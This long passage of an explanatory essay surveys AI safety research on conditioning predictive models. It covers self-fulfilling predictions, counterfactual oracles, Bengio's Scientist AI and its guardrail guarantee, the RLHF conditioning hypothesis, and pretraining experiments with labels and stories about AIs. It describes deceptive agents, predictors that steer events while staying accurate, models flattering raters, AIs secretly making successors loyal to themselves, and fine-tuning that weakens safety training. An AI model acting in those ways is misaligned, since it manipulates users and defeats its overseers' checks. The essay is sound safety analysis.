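Hubinger and colleagues list several experiments that don't need a powerful model. One compares the effects of increasingly improbable conditions, from a fall in chip production to every AI spontaneously melting. Another gives a model part of a textbook on electromagnetism but changes the number of dimensions of space to seven. The model might reproduce the original textbook, write science fiction, or work out the correct physics for seven dimensions. Only the last result would suggest that it can treat an unfamiliar condition as real and follow its consequences.

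In another experiment, researchers tell a model that somebody has built an advanced technology, such as machines made of individual molecules, and ask whether people or AIs built it. They could repeat the question after adding a ban on chip exports or the loss of the chip factories. If the answer shifted towards people, the condition would be working as intended on the model's stated beliefs. The model's predicted text could still reflect different beliefs, so researchers would also need to check whether its guesses about who wrote the text shifted the same way.

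## What happens when the prediction changes the outcome?

Even if the condition excludes every manipulator, the prediction itself can still affect the outcome. Unlike a weather forecast, a predicted plan can change what happens, because people ask for plans in order to act on them. Suppose the charity's director will carry out whatever plan the model produces, and asks it which plan the charity will follow this year. If the model predicts a dinner, the charity holds one, and if it predicts a matching sponsor, the charity looks for one. Any plan the director can carry out is a correct prediction, so accuracy no longer determines which one the model gives. Adding "and the plan worked" rules out hopeless plans and makes good ones more probable, but many correct answers remain.

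### Several correct predictions

Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a model trained on past stock prices and news, which investors ask for the price of a stock a year from now. If it predicts a fall and investors act on the prediction, they sell and the price falls. If it predicts a rise, they may buy and push the price up. Both predictions are fixed points, meaning that they are still true after people have reacted to them. If f(p) is what happens once people have heard the prediction p, a fixed point satisfies

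f(p) = p

Some yes-or-no questions have no correct public prediction. If "the road will be jammed" keeps drivers away and "the road will be clear" attracts them, both are wrong. Predicting a probability avoids this problem as long as people's reaction changes smoothly with the number they hear, as economists proved in 1954. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the usual problem is that more than one prediction would be correct. He gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors also read the answer, and how hard everyone works depends on it. Announcing 0.1 makes the chance 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. Announcing 0.8 would also be correct, but announcing a slightly different number would start a drift towards 0.1 or 0.9.

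### What training on past text teaches

A language model's predictions have no effect on its training text, which was already written. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that training does not favour models that account for their influence. Training does not penalise such models either, because the text contains no case in which the model's prediction should have changed something and didn't. The model's behaviour once its answers affect outcomes therefore depends on how it generalises. It may well have learned to reason about such effects, since people and earlier models have written about the consequences of their own forecasts.

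*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* reports preliminary tests in which GPT-3 seemed to draw on a typical range of human reactions to its output. A more capable model might keep only the self-fulfilling predictions from that range. According to the post, this would be about as safe as ordinary prediction if those predictions aren't too unlikely. The greater concern, according to the post, is a model that finds self-fulfilling predictions by a separate mechanism, since nothing would then keep its answers close to what normally happens.

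The post also suggests that scoring a model only on text that already exists would steadily push it away from considering its own influence. This is true only of a model that treats old text as something it can still affect. A model that can distinguish old text from text it can affect could consider its influence on the latter without lowering its training score, so the account by Hubinger and colleagues is more convincing. Scoring only on existing text also rules out fine-tuning on human ratings, and the model might be bad at predicting a future in which everybody uses it.

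### Why accuracy can favour the wrong future

The danger is greater if a model chooses whichever answer will turn out most accurate. Hubinger and colleagues think this is plausible but don't assume it. Such a model would tend to choose answers that lead to easily predicted outcomes, even if it were optimizing only the accuracy of its current prediction.

Heitzig's formula for the startup's chances lets us calculate the effect. The table uses the same penalty as language model training, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. A lower number means a more accurate prediction.

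| Announced chance of success | Chance after the announcement | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.23 |

The best answer by this measure is about 0.97, which isn't a fixed point. This is slightly too optimistic, but announcing it makes success so likely that the penalty falls. Announcing 0.02 also scores better than all three correct answers, because it makes failure nearly certain. The score depends on how predictable the startup's future is, not on whether that future is good. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about the whole world, noting that living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

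People might refuse to act on a prediction that ends in disaster, so the predictions that come true would mostly be ones that look good. Hubinger and colleagues think this could push the model toward predictable futures that look good to whoever reads the prediction, and they doubt that people can judge complicated futures far ahead. A prediction of a bad outcome can also come true when nobody wants it to. An investor who hears that a stock will fall does better by selling, even though all the investors would be better off if nobody sold.

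Developers could reward the model for choosing the self-fulfilling prediction with the best outcome, but the model would then be an agent pursuing that outcome, which is what they wanted to avoid.

### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody will read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a mechanism for this, in which a separate part of the system occasionally hides an answer from the users (an erasure event). Developers score the oracle only on the hidden answers, perhaps one in a hundred, by comparing them with what later happened. The oracle earns nothing for answers that people read, so it can't gain from influencing its readers. Its best policy is to give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody saw it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks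 with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as a diagram in which the real world has no path to the oracle's reward, so the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies disappears.

This design suits questions about future risks, where people want warnings that help them prevent the predicted harm. A counterfactual oracle can predict a disaster that people then prevent because they were warned.

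A counterfactual oracle suits other forecasts less well. Heitzig objects that the condition "assuming I never learn this answer" becomes false as soon as the user reads the answer. In his startup example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no information. A counterfactual oracle would therefore answer 0.4, and the founder's reaction to that answer would lower the chance to 0.31.

The director could ask the oracle what the charity would have done without advice, given that it succeeded. This counterfactual question is close to the one that conditioning was meant to answer, and the director would know that the plan wasn't selected for being self-fulfilling. But the prediction is about a charity that came up with the plan itself, and a charity that follows a model's instructions may carry it out less well. Scoring the prediction is also hard when a plan takes decades, because the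 developers have to wait to find out what happened.

Armstrong and O'Rorke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which limits how much information an answer can carry. This leaves less room for manipulation, but a long research plan wouldn't fit.

### Worlds without predictors

Hubinger and colleagues consider using the prompt to get a similar result, by conditioning on a world in which nobody sees the model's predictions. But people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictive model. If they did, the most probable explanation might be that a deceptive AI had already taken over.

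They prefer a condition based on chance. People commit to ignoring the model's answer whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and the user conditions on that number coming up. If the generator is truly random, a manipulator can't influence it, so the number coming up is no evidence that a manipulator exists. But the model may assign some probability to somebody having tampered with the generator. Suppose a manipulator exists with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and would always make the generator produce the number, which otherwise comes up one time in a thousand. Conditioning on the number then raises the probability of a manipulator to about 9%. With a coin toss, that probability would be only about 0.02%, but people who kept the commitment would have to ignore half of the model's real answers.

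The people in the predicted world could also notice that something very unlikely has happened. This would give them evidence that they are in a simulation, and they might behave differently as a result.

Hubinger and colleagues consider other predictive models a more serious problem. Even if nobody reads this model's answer, another model might predict what the answer would have been, and people might act on that. A model could also predict that similar models will give similar answers, and choose an answer that would come true if they all gave it. This could happen even in a world where the model doesn't exist, so predicting only the past isn't a complete safeguard either.

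They conclude that the user probably needs a world with no powerful AI, whereas avoiding manipulators only requires a world without malign AI. A world with no powerful AI is harder to get, because the condition must also rule out useful, well-behaved systems. They are still somewhat more hopeful about this approach than about getting a model to assume that people ignore its output.

### Consequence-blindness

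Another approach is to change the predictor instead of the world it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a proposal by Hudson and others in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* for a consequence-blind predictor, which ignores the influence of its own predictions when estimating how likely they are. It would need no special condition, because it would ignore that influence even when people read its predictions.

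Consequence-blindness, in which a model ignores the effects of its own predictions, is hard to define exactly because a prediction can affect its own accuracy in many ways. People react to it, other AIs anticipate it, and it changes which questions people ask next and how many. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model might ignore some of these effects if it learned a suitable decision theory, a rule for evaluating choices. One such theory ignores any effect a choice has through the behaviour of other agents. They also say that nobody knows how to control which decision theory a model learns, or whether ordinary training favours consequence-blindness.

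### Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal for a predictor without goals is Scientist AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI is designed to keep the intelligence, leave out the goals and greatly restrict the means. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument mathematically. Several of these researchers work at LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that Bengio founded.

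The Predictor, the Scientist AI's central component, estimates the probability that a statement is true given some context. Before training, developers would sort the data into facts, such as measurements and proofs, and records that somebody said something. "The Earth is flat" would enter the data only as a claim by a particular source on a particular date. The Predictor must also estimate whether each such claim is true, as part of explaining why somebody made it.

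A director would ask "if we hold a gala, what is the probability that we raise a million pounds?" instead of "this charity raised a million pounds; what did it do?" The director could ask separately whether the accounts would be honest. Unlike a prompt, these questions are about facts rather than observations. Something other than the Predictor has to suggest the gala. In this design, ordinary program code called the Scaffold proposes options, possibly with another AI's help, and asks the Predictor about them.

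This is close to planning by predicted results, which Hubinger and colleagues rejected. Bengio and colleagues think that asking about facts directly partly solves the problem of reading a model's latent knowledge, but they accept that the Predictor could have beliefs it can't express in language. Their design mainly uses predicted consequences to veto harmful options, not to search for the best one. A director who ranked thousands of plans by the Predictor's estimates would again be selecting for its mistakes.

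Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it must not favour a version of the Predictor because of the effects its answers would have. For example, developers can't choose between versions by their accuracy after release, because a version might have become accurate by influencing events. They can still record those events as data for a later model. Consequence-invariance differs from consequence-blindness because the Predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its own answers.

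Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The probability that it goes up is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor whose goal was to reach 10 could announce 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, steering the number without ever making a wrong forecast. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it has to treat up and down symmetrically, and a pull towards 10 would need an equal pull towards −10. It could still hold the number near zero, since that is symmetric, so the protection is incomplete even in this simple case. Bengio and colleagues also require only the training process to be invariant, not each version of the Predictor produced during training.

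### Choosing between correct answers

The Predictor treats each released answer as an action, as Ortega and colleagues proposed for sequence models. It estimates what would happen if the system announced the number q, and the Scaffold searches for a q that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the announcement. If several numbers qualify, the Scaffold chooses by written rules, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted chance of harm. Hubinger and colleagues associate this kind of choice with agents, but here it is made in code that people can read.

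Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of numbers. This would be the smallest set that contains exactly the results that could follow if readers acted on the whole set, any part of it, or no answer at all. In the startup example, if the oracle may only report ranges, and people react to a range much as they would to a number within it, the answer is "between 0.1 and 0.4". The lower end is the chance with no information, and the upper end is the fixed point that the founder would reach by asking repeatedly and reacting to each answer.

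The range leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, which are also correct. Including every fixed point gives 0.1 to 0.9, which tells the founder very little, and Heitzig doesn't settle which version is better. He also leaves open how to estimate reactions to answers that the oracle never gives. Including every fixed point would be even less useful for plans, because if the director will follow any advice, the answer would include nearly every plan the charity could carry out. The director would do better to ask how likely each plan is to succeed if the charity follows it, which is the question the Predictor answers.

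### The claimed guarantee

The Scaffold also contains a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. But a Predictor with hidden goals could underestimate the harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the risk by more than a set limit even with the guardrail in place, and they prove that

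P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

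The result depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small for harms that require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They say the number is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors could easily be related. If 1% of Predictors underestimated the harm of flattery in general, those Predictors might approve all 10,000 messages, and R would be about 1%.

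The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariant training, which doesn't directly reward Predictors for being dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors if they happened to share a feature that training rewards. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R in practice. They must also assume that an ideal Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail, since many answers that each add a little risk could together add a lot.

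The guarantee doesn't cover misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors that affect one another. That last situation led Hubinger and colleagues to ask for a world without any powerful AI. Misuse is also hard to distinguish from help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a defender who learns enough from an oracle to sabotage the attacker first, and it is then unclear which side the oracle should favour. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks and controls on the whole system. These would apply, for example, when an agent proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor estimates the consequences.

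The work is theoretical so far. Bengio and colleagues state what sorting facts and claims must achieve but don't provide a finished method for doing it. The Predictor wouldn't start from an existing language model, because such models learned from unsorted text, but they do suggest fine-tuning an existing model on sorted data as an early test of whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. They also suggest putting small self-fulfilling predictions into the training data, so that the Predictor learns to separate the effect of an announcement from the evidence behind it. To test the claim that R is small, researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those that do about equally well on the training objective. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

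## Are trained assistants still predictive models?

The arguments about manipulators, slowdowns and self-fulfilling predictions all assume a model that predicts. Commercial assistants start out that way, because pre-training teaches them to predict text. Developers then fine-tune them, usually in part with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward for training the assistant.

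If fine-tuning only conditions the model on something like "a helpful assistant wrote this reply", the assistant is still a predictor. Developers can try to choose a reward that picks out a safe author, but the assistant might still predict a manipulative one. Fine-tuning might instead produce an agent that pursues an objective, and Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect that changing the condition would stop such an agent from pursuing it. If a user asked for research from a world without AI, the agent could write whatever served its objective and make it look like that research.

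Having a model claim to be human can be a safeguard if the model predicts humans, because a human would make that claim. But training an agent to make the same claim teaches it to lie to its users, which Hubinger and colleagues think could make it much less aligned.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls the claim that RLHF produces a predictor with a fixed condition the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, and considers it plausible but uncertain. If the hypothesis is false, the paper argues, developers have no reason to expect RLHF to avoid producing deceptive models, which is a problem for anyone using RLHF, not only for the conditioning approach. If it is true, developers who want a real agent may be unable to get one with current techniques, and careful conditioning may be the only option.

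### How fine-tuning could produce an agent

RLHF could turn a predictive model into one that plans directly. To predict people who pursue goals, a model already needs some machinery for working out how to reach a goal. At the start of RLHF, the model may just predict a very helpful person or AI. But it no longer has to predict anyone else, so training can remove the machinery it used only for prediction and let the planning machinery choose the outputs.

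The hypothesis could also fail because the model has to store the condition. A prompt supplies the condition as input, whereas RLHF has to encode it in the model's parameters. The goal of plain prediction takes little space to describe, but "predict the next word of exactly this kind of helpful assistant" could take a lot. If training favours simple solutions regardless of where it starts, it may produce a deceptive agent, which doesn't have to store that description.

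Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the starting point of fine-tuning matters, since fine-tuning starts from a model they think is a predictor. In that case, developers could also force the model to keep its general ability to predict by mixing ordinary text prediction into the fine-tuning or adding a KL penalty.

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is a predictor or an agent. Hubinger and colleagues propose asking the model what it would do if people wanted to shut it down, or whether it wants money. But a predictor conditioned on an ambitious character would give the same answers as an ambitious agent. They suggest comparing the answers with those of humans, since a model that seeks power much more than people do is probably not just predicting a person. It could still be predicting an unusually ambitious character, and a deceptive agent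 could give harmless answers. They also propose looking for a prompt that makes the original model behave like the fine-tuned one. Finding one would suggest that fine-tuning only selected behaviour the original model could already produce.

### Reinforcement learning as Bayes' rule

The main theoretical support for the hypothesis comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They first show that, without a KL penalty, a model that maximises its average reward should always write the single text with the highest reward, because any other text lowers the average. This holds even if the reward captures perfectly what people want. Researchers have seen milder versions of this in translation, summarisation and programming, where models trained this way became less fluent and more repetitive.

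With the penalty, training maximises

J(π) = average of r(x) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the base model, π is the model in training, r(x) is the reward for the text x, and β is the strength of the penalty. The first section gave the best result of this training without a proof. Call it the target distribution, π\*:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(x) and putting the result into the first formula gives

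J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model in training, and the second is zero only when the model equals π\*. So the best possible model is the target distribution π\*, which is the posterior from Bayes' rule with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood.

In the charity example, suppose the reward for a plan is the logarithm of its chance of success. Then exp(r(x)/β) is that chance raised to the power 1/β, so this is a condition on success in which 1/β plays the same role as the guidance weight w in Frans and colleagues' work.

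| Penalty strength β | Letters and a dinner | Matching sponsor | Unusual scheme that nearly always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 12% |
| 1/3 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When the penalty's weight β is 1, reinforcement learning gives the same result as conditioning on success. As the penalty weakens, the model moves towards always choosing the best plan. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend having people estimate the probability that an output has the wanted property, and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. If that isn't possible, they suggest at least capping the reward, which limits how far the model can move.

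*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for whole trajectories, the sequences of states that an agent goes through. The proof puts no limits on the trained model's distribution over trajectories. But an agent in the world controls only its own actions, so when chance affects the outcome, the target distribution can include good luck that no policy can reproduce. Return-conditioned policies have the same problem. The problem doesn't arise for a model that only writes text.

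### Where practice departs from the theory

The proof describes the best possible result of training, and real training may stop far from it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some patterns in RLHF experiments. For example, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

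Developers also often limit the change by stopping training early rather than adding a penalty. Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty let a model earn more reward at the same KL divergence, but did not improve the real quality of its answers. Hubinger and colleagues infer that the kind of limit may not matter much in practice, though they don't believe the proof covers early stopping. The extra reward suggests that the two methods produce different policies, so equal quality doesn't show that both produce predictors.

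Mode collapse, in which a fine-tuned model settles on one successful way of answering and drops others that are just as good, is a more direct sign of trouble. In the target distribution, two texts with the same reward keep the relative probability they had in the base model. If the base model has ten equally good and equally likely ways to start a story, a model that has only added a condition should still use all ten. A fine-tuned model often uses one or two. Hubinger and colleagues read this as a hint that fine-tuned models might depart from the theory in other, more serious ways.

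They also have an explanation that doesn't involve agency. Pre-training penalises a model for giving a low probability to things people write, so the model learns to cover all of them and sometimes writes things nobody would. RLHF penalises it for writing things people dislike, but hardly penalises it for leaving out things they like, so its range of outputs narrows. They think this narrowing could be useful, because a model that often writes things no human would write predicts humans poorly.

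### One reward, several conditions

Even if fine-tuning only conditions the predictive model, developers may not know what it conditions on. Hubinger and colleagues compare two rewards for pictures. The first is 1 when a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, which is a clear condition. The second rewards pictures that people find beautiful. From that reward, the model could learn that the world is more beautiful than its training data suggested, or it could learn to predict a flatterer who wants the rater's approval. A reward for helpfulness likewise fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

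Bayes' rule shows why more training may not separate a sincere assistant from a pretender. If both would write the same answers, they get the same reward, and training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the base model makes the sincere assistant 90 times as probable as the pretender. That ratio stays the same after any amount of training, so the pretender keeps about 1% of their combined probability. Now suppose the pretender flatters the raters and its reward is one point higher. With β at 0.2, its relative probability rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its share rises to 62%.

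The raters may also disagree about the condition. Korbak and colleagues report that in two well-known RLHF projects, pairs of raters agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. They also report that most such projects hired their raters in one or two parts of the world. A model that predicts text these raters would like isn't necessarily predicting text by an honest or skilled author.

When two authors would receive the same reward, the result depends on how probable each was under the base model. Developers can influence this by changing the base model's training text, or by labeling that text so that the condition is explicit.

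### Labels during pre-training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested labelling the training text of small language models (124 million parameters). They placed a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on whether its automatic score passed a threshold. The models trained on all the text, and in use they always received the "good" marker. This method, which they called conditional training, is close to a return-conditioned policy with only two possible scores. They compared it with ordinary training, deleting bad documents, and three methods that change how much the model learns from each text.

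The comparison covered offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code, with 3.32 billion tokens of training data for each task. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It reduced ability only slightly on most tests of language understanding, though it did less well than deleting bad documents on one programming test. Deletion was nearly as good or better at keeping bad content out of the output, but it reduced general ability more on two of the three tasks.

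Using the labels from the beginning worked better than introducing them late. On leaking personal information, where lower scores are better, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013. Ordinary models switched to labelled text for the last half of training scored 0.0018, and those switched for the last tenth scored 0.0023. When another language model searched for prompts that would make the models leak personal information, the fully labelled model took ten rounds to reach the score that a late-labelled one reached after one. But all the models' scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

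In a forum post also called *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues argue that a model trained with conditional training can still be understood as a predictor of web text. They reason that the model never trains on its own output, so it can't influence its training data, and that training gives it no incentive to keep improving a score past the threshold. They add that RLHF can also be seen as conditioning, but that the condition is then much less clear. They present these arguments as hypotheses. Their experiments did not compare conditional training with RLHF, because they left out their attempts at reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the results were not competitive.

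In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on labelled text. They inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful text, covering about 5% of its length. When the model writes, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next. The model is in effect predicting the label of its own text, much as Hubinger and colleagues proposed for detecting AI authors.

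Maini and colleagues tested how often safety-trained models complied with harmful requests after a short fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pre-training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
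| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers and the search procedure | 8.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the other changes to the data, but the markers and the search procedure together more than halved what remained. A model that saw the markers only in fine-tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests. This suggests that markers last better when they are introduced early, but that model apparently also trained without the rewritten text, so the markers can't explain the whole gap.

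Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the labels and other safety data first appeared. They trained four models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. Three received the safety data from the beginning, after 20% of training or after 60%, and the fourth saw only safe text throughout. Under ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% generally gave the safest models before any fine-tuning, and using only safe text gave the least safe model. With the search procedure that relies on the marker, starting at the beginning was best.

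A model can't learn what a label excludes unless its data include examples of it. This is a reason to label AI-written text rather than delete it all to avoid AI authors. But harmful content is often visible in the text, while a manipulator's research paper may look like anyone else's. In all three studies, a classifier could also score the text without information about outside events. The studies show that outcome labels can steer a language model, but producing "good" sentences is much easier than producing a document that solved a hard problem.

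### Does the model infer who is writing?

Fine-tuning may have caused GPT-3.5 to credit an article to "an AI writer". In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the conditioning hypothesis. Their controlled experiment measured whether text about AIs changes what a model predicts when its prompt describes it as an AI assistant.

They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary text, and the second on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AIs in risky situations. The AIs behaved well in the third model's documents and badly in the fourth's. They then tested each model on questions with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own interests, such as secretly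 making its successor loyal to itself. The invented documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions, which were generated from articles and interviews. Another 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| What the model read | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
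| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Stories about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, including on situations the stories didn't cover. The evidence that stories about bad AIs do harm is weaker. Random guessing between two options would produce a bad choice 50% of the time, so rates of 45% and 51% could both come from models with little ability to predict what an AI assistant would do. The extra bad stories also made no difference on the textbook questions. The test measures which of two written actions a model picks, which may differ from what it does in a real task.

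Conditioning offers a natural explanation, in which the prompt picks out AI assistants and the model predicts the behaviour of those described in its training data. Anthropic's persona selection model, which treats an assistant as a character that the language model simulates, leads to the same expectation. A simpler explanation is that the model learned that one style of answer usually follows questions about AI, without inferring anything about a character. Tice and colleagues also ran personality tests, which could help distinguish these explanations. If changing the stories also changed traits the stories never mention, that would favour the character explanation.

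The effects lasted through fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they then asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AIs. This fits the view that fine-tuning selects from what the base model already predicts. It doesn't rule out that the fine-tuned model is an agent, since an agent could also keep habits from earlier training.

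Another result fits the simple version of that view less well. After fine-tuning, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made bad choices less often than the model trained on ordinary text. If fine-tuning just multiplied the base probabilities by the evidence, making bad AIs more probable before fine-tuning should have made them more probable after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of bad behaviour is easier to train away from it. In Bayesian terms, training on text about both good and bad AIs may teach the model to tell them apart, which would make the same fine-tuning examples stronger evidence for the good kind.

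Adding the good stories only in the last tenth of base-model training also gave most of the benefit. In the earlier experiments with labels for personal information, using the labels only in the last tenth was much less effective than using them throughout. This may be because describing a character gives the model something new to predict, while the labels had to undo a habit the model had already learned. Nobody has shown this directly, and the models and tasks were very different.

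Fine-tuning on bad examples also suggests that models generalise from an author's behaviour. Sam and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues from 2025 in which harmful fine-tuning on a single task made a model behave badly on others. A predictor could generalise this way by inferring what kind of author wrote the examples. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to the author being malicious, and a malicious author would write a harmful example one time in ten, while anyone else would do so one time in a thousand. One harmful example raises the probability of malice to about 50%, and two raise it to 99%. Malicious authors do other harmful things, so the model predicts those as well. Similar behaviour could also arise if fine-tuning strengthened a general tendency towards harmful output, without the model inferring anything about an author.

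### The growing share of reinforcement learning

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues based part of their case on how developers used computing power. The vast majority went to pre-training, and the researchers guessed that fine-tuning mostly brought out abilities the model already had from pre-training. If so, restricting fine-tuning would sacrifice little capability. They added that this reasoning might not hold if another way of training replaced this one.

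Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, especially on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model often writes a long chain of reasoning first and earns its reward for the final answer. This makes both parts of the 2023 premise less certain. However, Tice and colleagues wrote in 2026 that pre-training still typically accounts for most of the computing power and data. They cite 2025 reports by the developers of OLMo and DeepSeek, two families of openly released models. The balance could be different at companies that publish less.

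The share of computing power matters less than how far training moves the model. Suppose a task has ten steps and a pre-trained model gets each right one time in ten. It would complete the task once in ten billion attempts. Reinforcement learning can get it to succeed most of the time by starting with easier tasks and building up. If the trained model is still a conditioned predictor, it is conditioned on a success that the base model would produce once in ten billion attempts. For a success that rare, the limit on bad plans provides no guarantee, and a manipulator may be the more likely author of the plan.

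Even if the hypothesis is true, heavy reinforcement learning loses much of the safety that careful conditioning was meant to provide. A model trained to solve equations step by step won't necessarily come to predict a manipulator, because each stage of training requires only slightly more than the model can already do, and a checkable answer leaves little room for deception. But the reasoning that earns the reward doesn't have to resemble anything a person would write, and Hubinger and colleagues hold that we can trust a model's reasoning only if we know what kind of reasoner it is predicting.

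More reinforcement learning also gives a model a stronger incentive to learn that it is in training. In a comment, Jacob Pfau questioned the claim that this incentive is weak in pre-training, arguing that it grows as developers clean their data more strictly. Hubinger replied that such knowledge does help in pre-training, for example in predicting what AI companies will do, but less than in reinforcement learning, where the model acts directly in the world. Neither offered a measurement.

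### Has anyone tested the central claim?

No one appears to have tested whether asking for rarer successes makes a model predict a manipulator. The experiments with labels used them to request inoffensive or harmless text, and Tice and colleagues asked how an AI assistant would behave. None of these experiments made the requested success steadily rarer and measured what kind of author the model predicted.

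Hubinger and colleagues included several related experiments in their 2023 list of open problems. One is to show a model an expert and an amateur performance of the same task, ask whether a human or an AI produced each, and check whether its answers match the current abilities of people and AIs at that task. Another is to measure whether writing out its reasoning makes a model more likely to attribute a text to an AI. These experiments would test whether the model treats good work as evidence of an AI author. They wouldn't test the rest of the claim, that the predicted AI would write in order to mislead its reader, and a model too weak to mislead anyone can't provide much evidence about that.

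Researchers could test the arithmetic by training a model on a million documents from a small artificial world. In these documents, honest authors would report a modest success 100,000 times, a large one 1,000 times and an extraordinary one 10 times. A planted deceiver would write 33 documents at each level, each containing a recognisable kind of false advice. A model that learned these frequencies would predict the deceiver for 0.03% of modest successes, 3% of large ones and 77% of extraordinary ones. Asking for a success greater than any in the documents would be more informative, because the model would have no frequencies to copy and would have to work out who could have achieved it. Repeating the test after RLHF would show whether fine-tuning changes the model's predictions.
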